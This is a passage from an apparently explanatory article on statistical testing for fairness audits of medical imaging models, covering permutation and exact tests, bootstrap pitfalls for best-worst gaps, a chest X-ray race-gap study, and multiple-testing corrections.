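In the invented audit, the model missed 42 of the 260 cases, and each shuffle gives the small group a random 20 of them. On average 3.2 of the 20 are missed cases. The gap reaches 0.15 when there are at least six, which happens in 8.2% of all possible shuffles. No simulation is necessary, because the number of missed cases $X$ follows the hypergeometric distribution:

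$$P(X = k) = \binom{42}{k}\binom{218}{20-k} \Big/ \binom{260}{20}$$

Adding up the probabilities from $k = 6$ onward gives Fisher's exact test, the permutation test for a gap between two proportions. It matches the exact rank-sum calculation on the same data. Ronald Fisher illustrated the idea in 1935 with a colleague who claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. With four cups of each kind, a guesser has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting all eight correctly.

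The permutation test also works on data for which the bootstrap fails. When the model detects 8 of 8 cases in the small group, the bootstrap interval wrongly indicates that the model works better there. But in 28% of shuffles, the eight cases randomly assigned to the small group include no missed case, so the permutation test gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.28 for that group's advantage.

### When shuffling gives the wrong answer

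The permutation test is exact only if patients' results have the same distribution in both groups whenever there is no gap. Hit-or-miss results always meet this condition, because two groups of cases with equal sensitivity have identical distributions. As in the bootstrap, all images from one patient must stay together. With other measures or a careless shuffle, groups that perform equally well can still differ in ways that distort the test.

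Case mix is one such difference. Suppose the majority's 240 cases come from 480 patients and the small group's 20 cases from 200, and the auditor shuffles labels among all 680 patients. The shuffled small group then contains about 76 cases instead of 20, so its sensitivity varies much less. The standard error of the shuffled gaps is 0.050 instead of 0.086. The p-value drops from 0.08 to about 0.001, and the one-tailed test at the 0.05 level has a false positive rate of about 17%. Shuffling cases and non-cases separately prevents this error.

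Unequal variance is harder to avoid. Let the auditor compare the average of some measurement in groups of $m$ and $n$ patients, with variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$. Each shuffled group is a random mixture of both kinds of patient, so its variance is the pooled one, and the variance of the shuffled gap is

$$\frac{m\sigma_A^2 + n\sigma_B^2}{m+n}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{m}, \qquad\text{while the true one is}\qquad \frac{\sigma_A^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}$$

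Shuffling produces a standard error for the gap that in effect divides each group's variance by the other group's size. Suppose a model's signed errors average zero in both a small group of 20 patients and a majority group of 240, but their standard deviation is twice as large in the small group. The true standard error of the gap is then 1.75 times the shuffled one, and a one-tailed test at 0.05 has a false positive rate of 17%. If the small group's standard deviation were instead half the majority's, the rate would be 0.2%, and the test would miss many real gaps.

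A two-tailed test in the first situation would be significant 26% of the time, and the significant gaps would favor each group about equally often. An auditor could therefore easily report that a model disadvantages a group for which it performs slightly better. Equal group sizes remove the problem for averages but not for medians, for which Chung and Romano found that the test generally needs identical distributions.

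### Dividing each gap by its standard error

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, proposed a remedy for fairness audits. The auditor divides each gap by its estimated standard error, a step called studentization:

$$T = \frac{\hat\theta_1 - \hat\theta_2}{\sqrt{\hat V_1 + \hat V_2}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\theta_2$ are the two groups' values of the measure, and $\hat V_1$ and $\hat V_2$ are their estimated variances. The auditor recomputes both the gap and the standard error on every shuffle, then compares the observed $T$ with the shuffled values. In large samples without a true gap, $T$ has roughly a standard normal distribution whatever the variances are, so the observed and shuffled values are on the same scale. The test remains exact when the two groups have identical distributions.

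*Randomization Inference* describes an experiment on the log earnings of 50,742 people in a US survey. The researchers shifted the earnings of men and women so that both averaged zero, then repeatedly drew samples of 100 people with varying shares of men. The raw test gave too many false positives, especially after they reduced the women's variance to a third. The studentized test had about the right error rate throughout.

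Studentization relies on a variance estimate that is unreliable in a tiny group. In the invented audit, it leaves the one-tailed p-value at 0.082, because it does not change the order of the relevant shuffles, but raises the two-tailed p-value from 0.11 to 0.21. When a shuffle gives the small group at most one missed case, the estimated standard error is so small that a modest gap in that group's favour produces a large $T$, and the shuffle counts as more extreme than the observed result. For a gap in sensitivity, Fisher's test already handles the variance correctly, so studentization is more useful for measures such as AUROC or average error.

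### Several p-values from the same counts

Auditors can also use other tests, but these give different results on small groups. The table gives one-tailed p-values for the invented audit. It also gives each test's false positive rate at the 0.05 level if the true sensitivity is 0.85 in both groups, with separate rates for testing whether the model is worse in the small group and whether it is better.

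| Test | p-value | False positives, "worse" | False positives, "better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled z-test | 0.040 | 6% | 4% |
| Unpooled z-test | 0.077 | 3% | 13% |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.082 | 3% | 2% |
| Fisher's test with mid-p | 0.054 | 5% | 4% |

Both z-tests divide the gap by a standard error and compare the result with the normal distribution. The unpooled test uses the small group's own sensitivity of 0.70, which gives a standard error of 0.105. The pooled test uses the overall sensitivity of 0.84 for both groups, which gives 0.086.

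The unpooled test is particularly unreliable when the small group happens to do well. If the model misses none of the group's 20 cases, the group's estimated variance is zero, as in the bootstrap. The test's standard error then includes no uncertainty about the perfect score, and in 13% of audits the test finds an advantage that does not exist.

*A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) shows that the pooled test is the large-sample version of Fisher's test, yet here its p-value is half as large as Fisher's. Most of the difference comes from how the two tests count one outcome, a shuffle that gives the small group exactly six missed cases. This outcome has a probability of 5.6%, and Fisher's test counts all of it. The pooled test uses the area under a normal curve starting at exactly six, which includes only about half of it. The mid-p version of Fisher's test also counts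 half, which gives a p-value of 0.054. The close agreement between Fisher's test and the unpooled test is a coincidence.

Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, reviewed the options and found no method that is best in every respect. Fisher's test keeps its false-positive rate at or below the chosen level, but it loses power when the actual rate is lower than that level. With 42 missed cases in total, it can be significant at 0.05 only if the small group has at least seven of them, which happens by chance 2.6% of the time rather than the 5% allowed.

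Boschloo's test recovers some of that power. It ranks all possible results by their Fisher p-values, without fixing the total number of missed cases. Its p-value is the probability of a result ranked at least as extreme as the observed one, calculated at the shared sensitivity that makes this probability largest. It is never less powerful than Fisher's test and still keeps the false-positive rate within the chosen limit. The gain from such tests can be large. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) gives an example with ten patients per group and true rates of 0.49 and 0.99, where Fisher's test has 60% power and three exact alternatives have 80%.

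If a strict guarantee is unnecessary, Fay and Hunsberger accept the mid-p version as a good approximation to these stronger tests. They cite calculations for 3,125 combinations of sample size and true rate, in which the mid-p false positive rate was typically at or below 5% for 90 to 95% of the combinations. For an audit with 20 cases in one group, Boschloo's test or mid-p is a better choice than either z-test.

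The two-tailed p-value for Fisher's exact test can be calculated in two ways. Common software adds up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the observed one, which gives 0.11 in the invented audit. Doubling the one-tailed p-value gives 0.16. Fay and Hunsberger recommend doubling because it supports a claim about direction, and researchers usually want to know which group is worse off.

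### Fixing the test before seeing the data

One test gives a p-value of 0.040 and another gives 0.082, so an auditor could make the gap significant or not by choosing the test after seeing the results. Suppose the auditor tests for a gap in each direction at the 0.05 level and reports the smallest p-value among the four tests in the table. If the true sensitivity is 0.85 in both groups, the auditor will find a significant gap in about 19% of audits, compared with at most 10% for a valid test run in both directions. Choosing analyses for their significance is known as p-hacking. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, list 12 ways of doing it and use simulations to measure their effect on false positives. An audit plan should therefore name the exact version of the test, including whether it is pooled and how it handles two tails.

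The plan should also fix the number of patients, because one more patient can change the result when samples are small. Fay and Hunsberger give an example in which 5 of 9 successes in one group and 7 of 7 in the other have a two-sided exact p-value of 0.0496. An eighth patient in the second group raises it to 0.172 if the result is a failure, and to 0.051 even if it is a success. An auditor who was free to stop at seven patients could therefore report a significant result that would have been lost with an eighth.

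Repeated testing is a more serious version of this problem, because a hospital may want to check a deployed model as new cases arrive. Testing at the 0.05 level after each fifth of the data raises the false positive rate to about 14%. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) repeated a permutation test in this way on credit, census and health insurance data and found greatly inflated false positive rates. Halving the significance level at each new test controlled these errors when the data came from a stable population, but made the procedure slow to detect unfairness.

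They propose a test that an auditor can check after every patient. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model treats the groups differently. Each round brings one case from each group, with results $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ (1 if detected, 0 if missed), and the wealth $K$ changes to

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,[1 + \lambda_t (Y_0 - Y_1)]$$

The gambler sets the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the round's results. If sensitivity is equal in both groups, no betting strategy has an expected profit, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore declare a gap as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with a false positive rate of at most 5% however long the monitoring lasts.

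In the experiments, this method usually detected unfairness sooner than repeated permutation tests with corrected significance levels. But for true sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.70, even the best constant stake multiplies the wealth by only about 1.03 per round on average, so reaching 20 takes roughly 90 cases from each group. The method therefore suits long-term monitoring better than a single audit with 20 cases.

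### The meval toolbox

Sutariya and Petersen built the studentized permutation test into their *meval* software. The user supplies a table of predictions, true labels and patient attributes, and limits how many attributes to combine. The software then tests each subgroup against a comparison group and applies the Holm correction for multiple tests.

Each shuffle needs its own standard error. Bootstrapping it with 1,000 resamples would require ten million evaluations for one comparison with 10,000 shuffles. Sutariya and Petersen therefore use a variance formula wherever one exists. For a large report, the software ranks subgroups by a combination of p-value and gap size and displays the top ones, so readers see results selected for being extreme.

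In the first case study, a neural network classified skin lesions from a public image collection, and accuracy but not AUROC differed significantly between subgroups. Studentization cannot prevent a significant accuracy gap when disease frequency makes the subgroups' accuracies truly different. Images of different lesions from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets, which Sutariya and Petersen considered unimportant. Multiple lesions per patient also affect the permutation test, because shuffling images individually would ignore the correlation between images from the same patient.

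The chest X-ray study avoids that problem by keeping one image per patient. The researchers sampled up to 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, which gave 1,757 test images. For the label "No finding", specificity is the share of patients with a disease label whom the model does not declare healthy. It differed significantly between racial groups, as in earlier research, while AUROC did not. Studies of many models would be needed to determine whether ranking gaps are generally smaller than threshold gaps.

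However, the sampling design made the AUROC test much less sensitive than the specificity test. Each racial group has only about 35 "No finding" images but more than 300 images with a disease. Specificity depends only on the disease images, while AUROC depends on both sets. With an AUROC of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.75, comparing one group with the other four at the study's 0.01 level would require a gap of about 0.13 in AUROC but only 0.07 in specificity, even before the Holm correction. The test could easily have missed a moderate difference in AUROC.

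### Which patients to compare with

*meval* compares a subgroup defined by several attributes with the patients who differ on every one of those attributes, which Sutariya and Petersen call the complementary group. They wanted to avoid testing every pair of subgroups or comparing overlapping groups such as women and young women. A fixed rule also prevents the auditor from choosing a comparison after seeing the results.

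The rule can leave out a large part of the test set. If half the patients are women and a tenth of each sex is under 25, women under 25 make up 5% of patients and the complementary group of older men 45%. The other half, young men and older women, is left out. With three attributes that each split the patients evenly, the comparison leaves out three quarters of the patients.

The lost precision is often tolerable because the small group supplies most of the uncertainty. In the invented audit, reducing the comparison group from 240 cases to 60 would raise the standard error only from 0.105 to 0.112. The larger problem is what the gap means, as these two invented patterns of sensitivity illustrate:

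| | Women under 25 | Men under 25 | Women 25 and over | Men 25 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age effect only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Hidden gap | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the complementary comparison gives young women a gap of 0.15, but the model does equally badly for young men, so the gap does not show a particular problem with young women. In the second row the gap is zero, although the model works worse for young women than for young men or older women. With equal numbers of cases in the four groups, comparing young women with all other patients would give a gap of 0.10 in both rows.

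Comparing with all other patients is therefore the better default for testing whether a model performs worse for a subgroup than for everyone else. It uses all the data and can detect the second pattern. However, other disadvantaged patients in the comparison group make the gap smaller, a problem that comparing with the complementary group avoids. To find out which attribute matters, the auditor can change one at a time, comparing young women first with young men and then with older women. These comparisons distinguish the two patterns in the table, but each is an additional test that needs to be in the audit plan.

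## Gaps between the best and the worst group

The tests above compare two groups that the auditor picks in advance. When an attribute has more than two groups, many audits instead report the best-worst gap, the highest group value minus the lowest. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), for example, uses this gap in AUROC as its main fairness measure. Because the gap always compares the two groups with the most extreme results, it overstates the true differences between groups.

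### Why equal groups still show a gap

Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 0.80 in each of four groups, and the test set has 100 cases per group. Each observed sensitivity then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20/100} = 0.04$. The four groups might come out at 0.83, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.76, for a gap of 0.07. The observed gap would be zero only if the model detected the same number of cases in every group. Because the gap can never be negative, chance errors in it don't cancel over many audits the way they do for a single group's sensitivity.

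If $K$ groups have the same true value and the same standard error, and sampling variation is roughly normal, the average gap is

$$E[\text{gap}] = d_2(K) \times SE, \qquad d_2(K) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[1 - \Phi(x)^K - (1-\Phi(x))^K\right] dx$$

SAS's *D2 Function* gives this formula for the multiplier $d_2$, which engineers use to monitor variation in manufacturing. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists its values, including 1.128 for two groups, 2.059 for four and 2.704 for seven. The gap between the best and worst of the four groups in the example therefore averages 2.059 × 0.04 = 0.08, although the model detects the disease equally well in all of them.

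The table shows what happens when an auditor divides the same 400 cases into more groups. The last column gives the gap that 5% of audits would exceed by chance alone.

| Groups | Cases per group | Standard error | Average gap | Exceeded in 5% of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.028 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.063 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.089 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

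More groups mean more chances for an extreme value, and smaller groups make each value noisier. A model will therefore tend to look less fair when patients are grouped by both race and age than by race alone, even if it performs equally well for every group.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. They computed six summaries of the differences between groups, including the best-worst gap, the ratio of best to worst, and the variance. All six were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups.

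An auditor can't correct this bias by subtracting the average gap that chance alone would produce, because the bias depends on how close the groups' true values are, which the auditor doesn't know. If one of two groups truly has a sensitivity 0.30 higher than the other, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, the same group will have the higher observed sensitivity in practically every audit. The observed gap then averages 0.30 and needs no correction.

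### Why an ordinary bootstrap interval cannot test for zero

A bootstrap interval for the best-worst gap will almost never include zero, even when the observed gap is zero. Suppose the model happens to detect exactly 80 of 100 cases in each of the four groups. The resampled sensitivities still scatter around 0.80 with a standard error of 0.04, and the 95% percentile interval for the gap runs from about 0.02 to 0.16. An auditor who used this interval as a test would report a significant gap even though the four observed sensitivities are identical.

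In a more typical audit, the observed values already differ by chance, and resampling adds more variation. The variance of each resampled value around the true value is then about twice the sampling variance. The resampled gaps average about 0.12, compared with 0.08 for the observed gap and zero for the true gap.

Testing more patients makes all these numbers smaller but doesn't solve the problem. Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, proved that when estimates are normally distributed in large samples, the standard bootstrap works for a function of them only if the function is differentiable at the true values. Their examples include the absolute value of a mean, which has a kink at zero, and the larger of two means, which has a kink where they are equal. The best-worst gap has a kink whenever groups tie for the highest or lowest value, as they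 all do when a model is perfectly fair. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) describes a related failure, for an estimated mean that cannot be negative when the true mean is zero. If one group is clearly best and another clearly worst, the true values are far from a kink and the bootstrap interval is reasonable.

Software makes the mistake easy. Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, can bootstrap the difference between groups and report percentiles. In its user guide, *Confidence Interval Estimation* says a difference of zero is usually good, and advises users to look only at how wide the intervals are and whether they need more data. An auditor who has not read that page could easily treat an interval from 0.02 to 0.16 as proof of unfairness.

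### Measuring the spread between groups

Lum and colleagues recommend the variance between groups instead of the best-worst gap, because its bias has a simple formula. Let $Y_k$ be the observed value in group $k$, $\mu_k$ the true value and $\sigma_k$ the standard error. Write $S^2(Y)$ for the variance of the observed values across the $K$ groups (the sum of their squared distances from the mean, divided by $K-1$) and $S^2(\mu)$ for the variance of the true values. Then

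$$E[S^2(Y)] = S^2(\mu) + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}{K}$$

The observed variance is too high by the average sampling variance, so the auditor subtracts an estimate of it:

$$\hat V = S^2(Y) - \frac{\hat\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \hat\sigma_K^2}{K}$$

The auditor sets a negative result to zero. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine clinical trials use it to measure how much results vary between studies.

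The four-group audit from the discussion of partial pooling had sensitivities of 0.85, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.70, based on 240, 60, 40 and 20 cases. Their variance is 0.0083 and the average sampling variance is 0.0043. Subtracting the second from the first gives a corrected variance of 0.0040, which lowers the standard deviation between groups from 0.091 to 0.063. Chance accounts for about half of the observed variance, mostly because of the group with 20 cases.

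Even this estimator fails if the auditor simply bootstraps it, because of the second layer of variation. For a proportion, the variance of a resampled value $Y_k^*$ around the true one is

$$\left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right)\frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{n_k}$$

Lum and colleagues therefore subtract almost twice as much in each resample, which they call the double-corrected estimator:

$$\hat V^* = S^2(Y^*) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right)\frac{Y_k^*(1-Y_k^*)}{n_k}$$

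They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The table shows how often the 95% percentile interval contained the true variance.

| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, sizes 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
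| Unequal performance, sizes 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

With equal groups, the uncorrected interval wrongly excluded zero in every simulation, while the double-corrected interval did so in less than 1%. The double-corrected interval is therefore somewhat conservative as a test.

Lum and colleagues also applied the method to census data, with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. For the gaps in sensitivity between racial groups and between age groups, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The uncorrected intervals are not evidence of a difference, since they would have excluded zero even if the groups did not differ.

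The correction is weakest for the smallest groups. It estimates a group's sampling variance from the observed proportion, so a group adds nothing to the correction if all 8 of its 8 cases were detected, or if it has only one person. Lum and colleagues note that many combinations of race and age band in the census data contain a single person. Dividing by $n_k - 1$ instead of $n_k$ in the single correction removes the bias for groups of two or more, but no formula can estimate the variance from one patient.

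### The recentred range test

The corrected variance describes how much groups differ overall. To test the best-worst gap itself, Lotfinia and colleagues estimate how large it would be if all groups had the same true value. Their test has five steps:

1. Compute the measure $\hat\theta_g$ in each group, and the observed gap $D = \max_g \hat\theta_g - \min_g \hat\theta_g$.
2. Draw patients with replacement, keep all images of each drawn patient, and compute the resampled values $\hat\theta_g^*$.
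3. Subtract each group's observed value from its resampled value: $\delta_g^* = \hat\theta_g^* - \hat\theta_g$.
4. Take the range of these deviations: $D^* = \max_g \delta_g^* - \min_g \delta_g^*$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $B$ resamples, for example 1,000, and compute the share of ranges at least as large as the observed gap.

With the usual correction that counts the observed data as one more resample, the p-value is

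$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{D^* \ge D\}}{B+1}$$

The third step removes the observed differences between groups but keeps each group's sampling variation, so $D^*$ behaves like the gap of a fair model tested on groups of these sizes. The auditor has to subtract before taking the range. With only two groups, the procedure is the two-sided version of the recentred bootstrap test described earlier.

In the four-group audit, the observed gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. One resample might give sensitivities of 0.86, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60. These deviate from the observed sensitivities by 0.01, −0.05, 0.05 and −0.10, a range of 0.15. Over many resamples, the range averages about 0.13 and reaches 0.20 about 15% of the time, so the observed gap is not significant.

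The smallest group dominates this calculation. For these four groups, the gap would have to exceed roughly 0.25 to be significant at 0.05. A gap of 0.15 between the majority and the group with 60 cases could be significant in a two-group test, but the range test would not detect it because the group with 20 cases adds so much noise. An auditor can reduce the problem by dividing each deviation by its standard error, as in the studentized permutation test.

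Like the ordinary bootstrap, the test treats a perfect score such as 8 of 8 as exact. A permutation test, which shuffles the group labels and recomputes the best-worst gap, avoids this. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) uses a permutation test for a similar purpose. Its "u-value" summarises how extreme the observed unfairness is compared with that of a hypothetical, perfectly fair model, and can be computed for any fairness measure.

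### Race gaps in chest X-ray models

Lotfinia and colleagues applied the recentred test to ten public datasets with 702,206 chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. Their main panel has 133 models, and 117 of them classify chest X-rays (nine public image encoders, each with classifiers for 13 findings). Only two of the chest X-ray datasets record race: MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford. The researchers corrected for the number of tests by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

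| Race gap within one hospital | Significant in AUROC | Significant in FPR | Median FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0 of 117 models | 107 of 117 | 0.12 |
| CheXpert | 0 of 117 models | 54 of 117 | 0.06 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the race group with the highest false-alarm rate thus typically had 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the lowest rate.

The two measures can disagree because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients within a group. Suppose the scores of healthy patients in group A follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of sick patients have mean 1.5. In group B, all scores are lower by 0.4. The AUROC is 0.86 in both groups, because subtracting the same number from every score changes no ranking. But a shared threshold of 0.66 gives these error rates:

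| | AUROC | Sensitivity | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Group B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Group B has fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The same pattern appeared in MIMIC-CXR, where the race group with the lowest FPR also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 if the two rankings were unrelated. Among patients under 40, the typical FPR was 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for White patients, but the typical sensitivity was also lower, at 50% compared with 70%. An audit that reported only the FPR would have made the models look better for Hispanic or Latino patients. The evidence for this trade-off is weaker in CheXpert, where one group had both lowest rates in 48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance.

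Changing how the encoders were pretrained made little difference to the race gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues built another 299 models from 22 encoders that they pretrained themselves and one with random, untrained weights. None had a significant race gap in AUROC in either hospital. The median FPR gap within hospitals was 0.092 with the public encoders, 0.093 with the untrained encoder and 0.096 after pretraining on race-balanced data. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that a developer who finds a race gap should first examine the decision threshold.

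That advice is plausible but untested, since the study included no method that changes the threshold. A shift in scores can also be correct. If a finding is rarer in one group, a well-calibrated model can give that group lower scores, and a shared threshold will then produce fewer false alarms and more missed cases for that group.

As Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge, the absence of significant AUROC gaps doesn't show that the models rank patients equally well in every group. In MIMIC-CXR, the median observed gap was 0.060, but a typical model needed a gap above 0.082 for significance. The FPR test is more sensitive because most X-rays lack any given finding, which gives the test far more images.

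Results were similar for race and sex but different for age. Sex gaps in FPR were significant in four of five chest X-ray datasets, but sex gaps in AUROC were significant only in the Spanish dataset PadChest. The AUROC gaps there were mainly for an enlarged heart, for which seven of the nine encoders ranked women's X-rays better. Age gaps within hospitals were significant in 116 of the 117 models for FPR and in 64 for AUROC, so the models often also ranked patients less well in some age groups.

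The study has other limits. Both hospitals with race records are in the United States. Every model is a simple classifier on top of a fixed encoder, so fully trained models might behave differently. Each model uses one threshold, set to give a sensitivity of 0.80 on validation data. Two of the nine encoders were pretrained on test images. For one, the published training list includes 114,625 of the 125,992 chest X-ray test images. Removing both encoders left the main pattern unchanged.

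### Combining hospitals can create a race gap

When Lotfinia and colleagues tested all patients together instead of testing each hospital separately, the race gap in AUROC became significant in 40 of the 117 models. The race groups come from the two hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races.

Combining data from two hospitals can produce a sensitivity gap between groups that exists in neither hospital. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases in one hospital and 70% in the other, whatever the patient's race. If 80% of group A's cases come from the first hospital, the model's combined sensitivity for group A is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86. If only 20% of group B's cases come from that hospital, the model's combined sensitivity for group B is 0.74, which leaves a gap of 0.12. Combined AUROC has a further complication because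 it also compares sick patients from one hospital with healthy patients from the other.

Mixing the two hospitals is a better explanation for most of the 40 results than the larger sample, though the larger sample could explain some of them because it makes small gaps easier to detect. Lotfinia and colleagues also measured the gap within each hospital and averaged the two, which uses patients from both hospitals without mixing them. After they removed the two encoders that had seen test images, none of the remaining 91 models had a significant average race gap in AUROC.

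An earlier version of the study, called *FRAME*, reported significant race gaps in AUROC for 79 of 130 combinations of encoder and finding. That analysis combined the datasets and counted images instead of patients. It also put every X-ray from the four datasets without race records into the category "Other", so the race gaps partly reflected differences between hospitals.

Separating patients further can help, but it makes the estimates less precise. Insurance groups differ in age, for example, so the researchers compared them within age bands at each hospital. The median insurance gap in FPR fell from 0.089 to 0.063, while the gap expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054 because the groups were smaller. Most of the gaps were no longer significant. In the finest divisions, a median of only 258 of the 1,000 resamples were usable for the race gap in AUROC, presumably because the others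 left some group without a case.

### Reanalysing nine published studies

The original scores and patient identifiers of most published studies are not public, so Lotfinia and colleagues adapted their test to use only each group's reported value and size. They applied it to nine studies covering six types of medical imaging.

| Published gaps between patient groups | Significant |
|---|---|
| AUROC of models | 0 or 1 of 34, depending on the variance formula |
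| Sensitivity or FPR of models | 36 of 49 |

One of the studies also measured dermatologists, and their results followed the same pattern. Neither of their two gaps in AUROC was significant, but all four gaps in sensitivity or FPR were. Differences in diagnostic thresholds may therefore matter for human readers too.

Some published gaps are far too large to be due to chance. In a study of diabetic eye disease with 100 diseased images per group, sensitivity differed between skin tones by 0.50, which is at least seven standard errors. Most of the chest X-ray gaps in sensitivity or FPR also remained too large to be due to chance after the rough correction for repeated images described earlier.

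The AUROC result is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 34 gaps, 20 come from a single study of abdominal CT scans, which compared sexes and age groups across ten versions of one model. Its groups had 75 to 127 cases, and the reported gaps ranged from 0.010 to 0.056, too small to detect reliably with so few patients. The study concluded that its training method did not increase discrimination by age or sex. The contrast between ranking and error rates in the published studies therefore depends mainly on the other 14 AUROC gaps.

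## Testing many subgroups and metrics at once

The range test gives one p-value for all the groups of one attribute, but a full audit also covers several attributes, measures and diseases. If a model has no gaps at all and the auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the probability of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Twenty tests are few for an audit. Suppose a chest X-ray model reports 13 findings, and the hospital records sex, four age bands and five race groups. Comparing each group with all other patients takes ten comparisons, since the two sexes need only one. If the auditor tests AUROC, plus sensitivity and FPR at two thresholds, each comparison needs five tests per finding, or 650 in all. Even if there were no real gaps, about 32 of these tests would be significant at the 0.05 level. Adding every two-way and three-way combination of sex, age and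 race raises the number of tests to 5,720 and the expected number of false positives to about 286.

Tests that share patients are correlated, so their false positives come in clusters, although the average number of false positives doesn't change. If the model happens to miss several older women, gaps can appear for women, for older patients and for older women. A reader may mistake these gaps for three independent pieces of evidence, when they all come from the same chance errors.

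### Four corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose an auditor tests whether sensitivity is lower in each of ten subgroups. One is the small group from the invented audit, with a p-value of 0.082 from Fisher's exact test. The table lists the ten p-values in order, with the limit each correction sets at an overall level of 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
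|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.082 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.21, 0.44, 0.73 | 0.0050 | up to 0.0500 | up to 0.0500 | up to 0.0171 |
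| Significant gaps | 6 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

With $m$ tests, Bonferroni compares every p-value with $0.05/m$. Holm starts with the smallest p-value and compares the one at rank $i$ with $0.05/(m-i+1)$, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Both methods keep the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive, at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. Holm rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for tests.

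Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate instead. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes how to flag subgroups with it. The auditor finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, then flags every group up to that rank. In the table, $k$ is 5, so the group at rank 4 is flagged even though its p-value of 0.021 is above its own limit. The rule works because a limit of $0.05k/m$ lets through at most about $0.05k$ false positives by chance, which is 5% of the $k$ flagged groups. The 5% is an average over many audits, and the groups nearest the limit are the most likely to be false positives.

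Benjamini-Yekutieli divides the Benjamini-Hochberg limits by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is 2.9 for ten tests and 6.1 for 240, but it controls the false discovery rate under any kind of correlation. Benjamini-Hochberg needs independent tests or a form of positive correlation. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès prove that Benjamini-Hochberg works in large samples for overlapping groups. The proof applies when the measure counts yes-or-no results, as sensitivity does, and the auditor compares each group with a value known in advance. It doesn't cover a reference value estimated from the same patients, but in their experiments on census data the false discovery rate stayed well below its limit with an estimated value too. Benjamini-Yekutieli is more useful when an auditor tests pairs of groups, because those comparisons can be negatively correlated.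 For example, an unusually low result in group B makes A look better than B and B look worse than C.

None of the four methods can repair p-values that are wrong to begin with, such as those from rank-sum tests on bootstrap resamples.

### Which tests belong together

Tests that share a correction are called a family. A workable rule is to put tests in one family if a significant result in any of them would lead to the same decision. If a hospital will withhold a model because of a sensitivity gap in any of ten groups, the ten sensitivity tests form a family. Tests of FPR can form a second family if an FPR gap would lead to a different decision, such as changing the threshold. But the auditor then can't claim a 5% limit on the chance of a false positive for the broader statement that the model has any gap at all.

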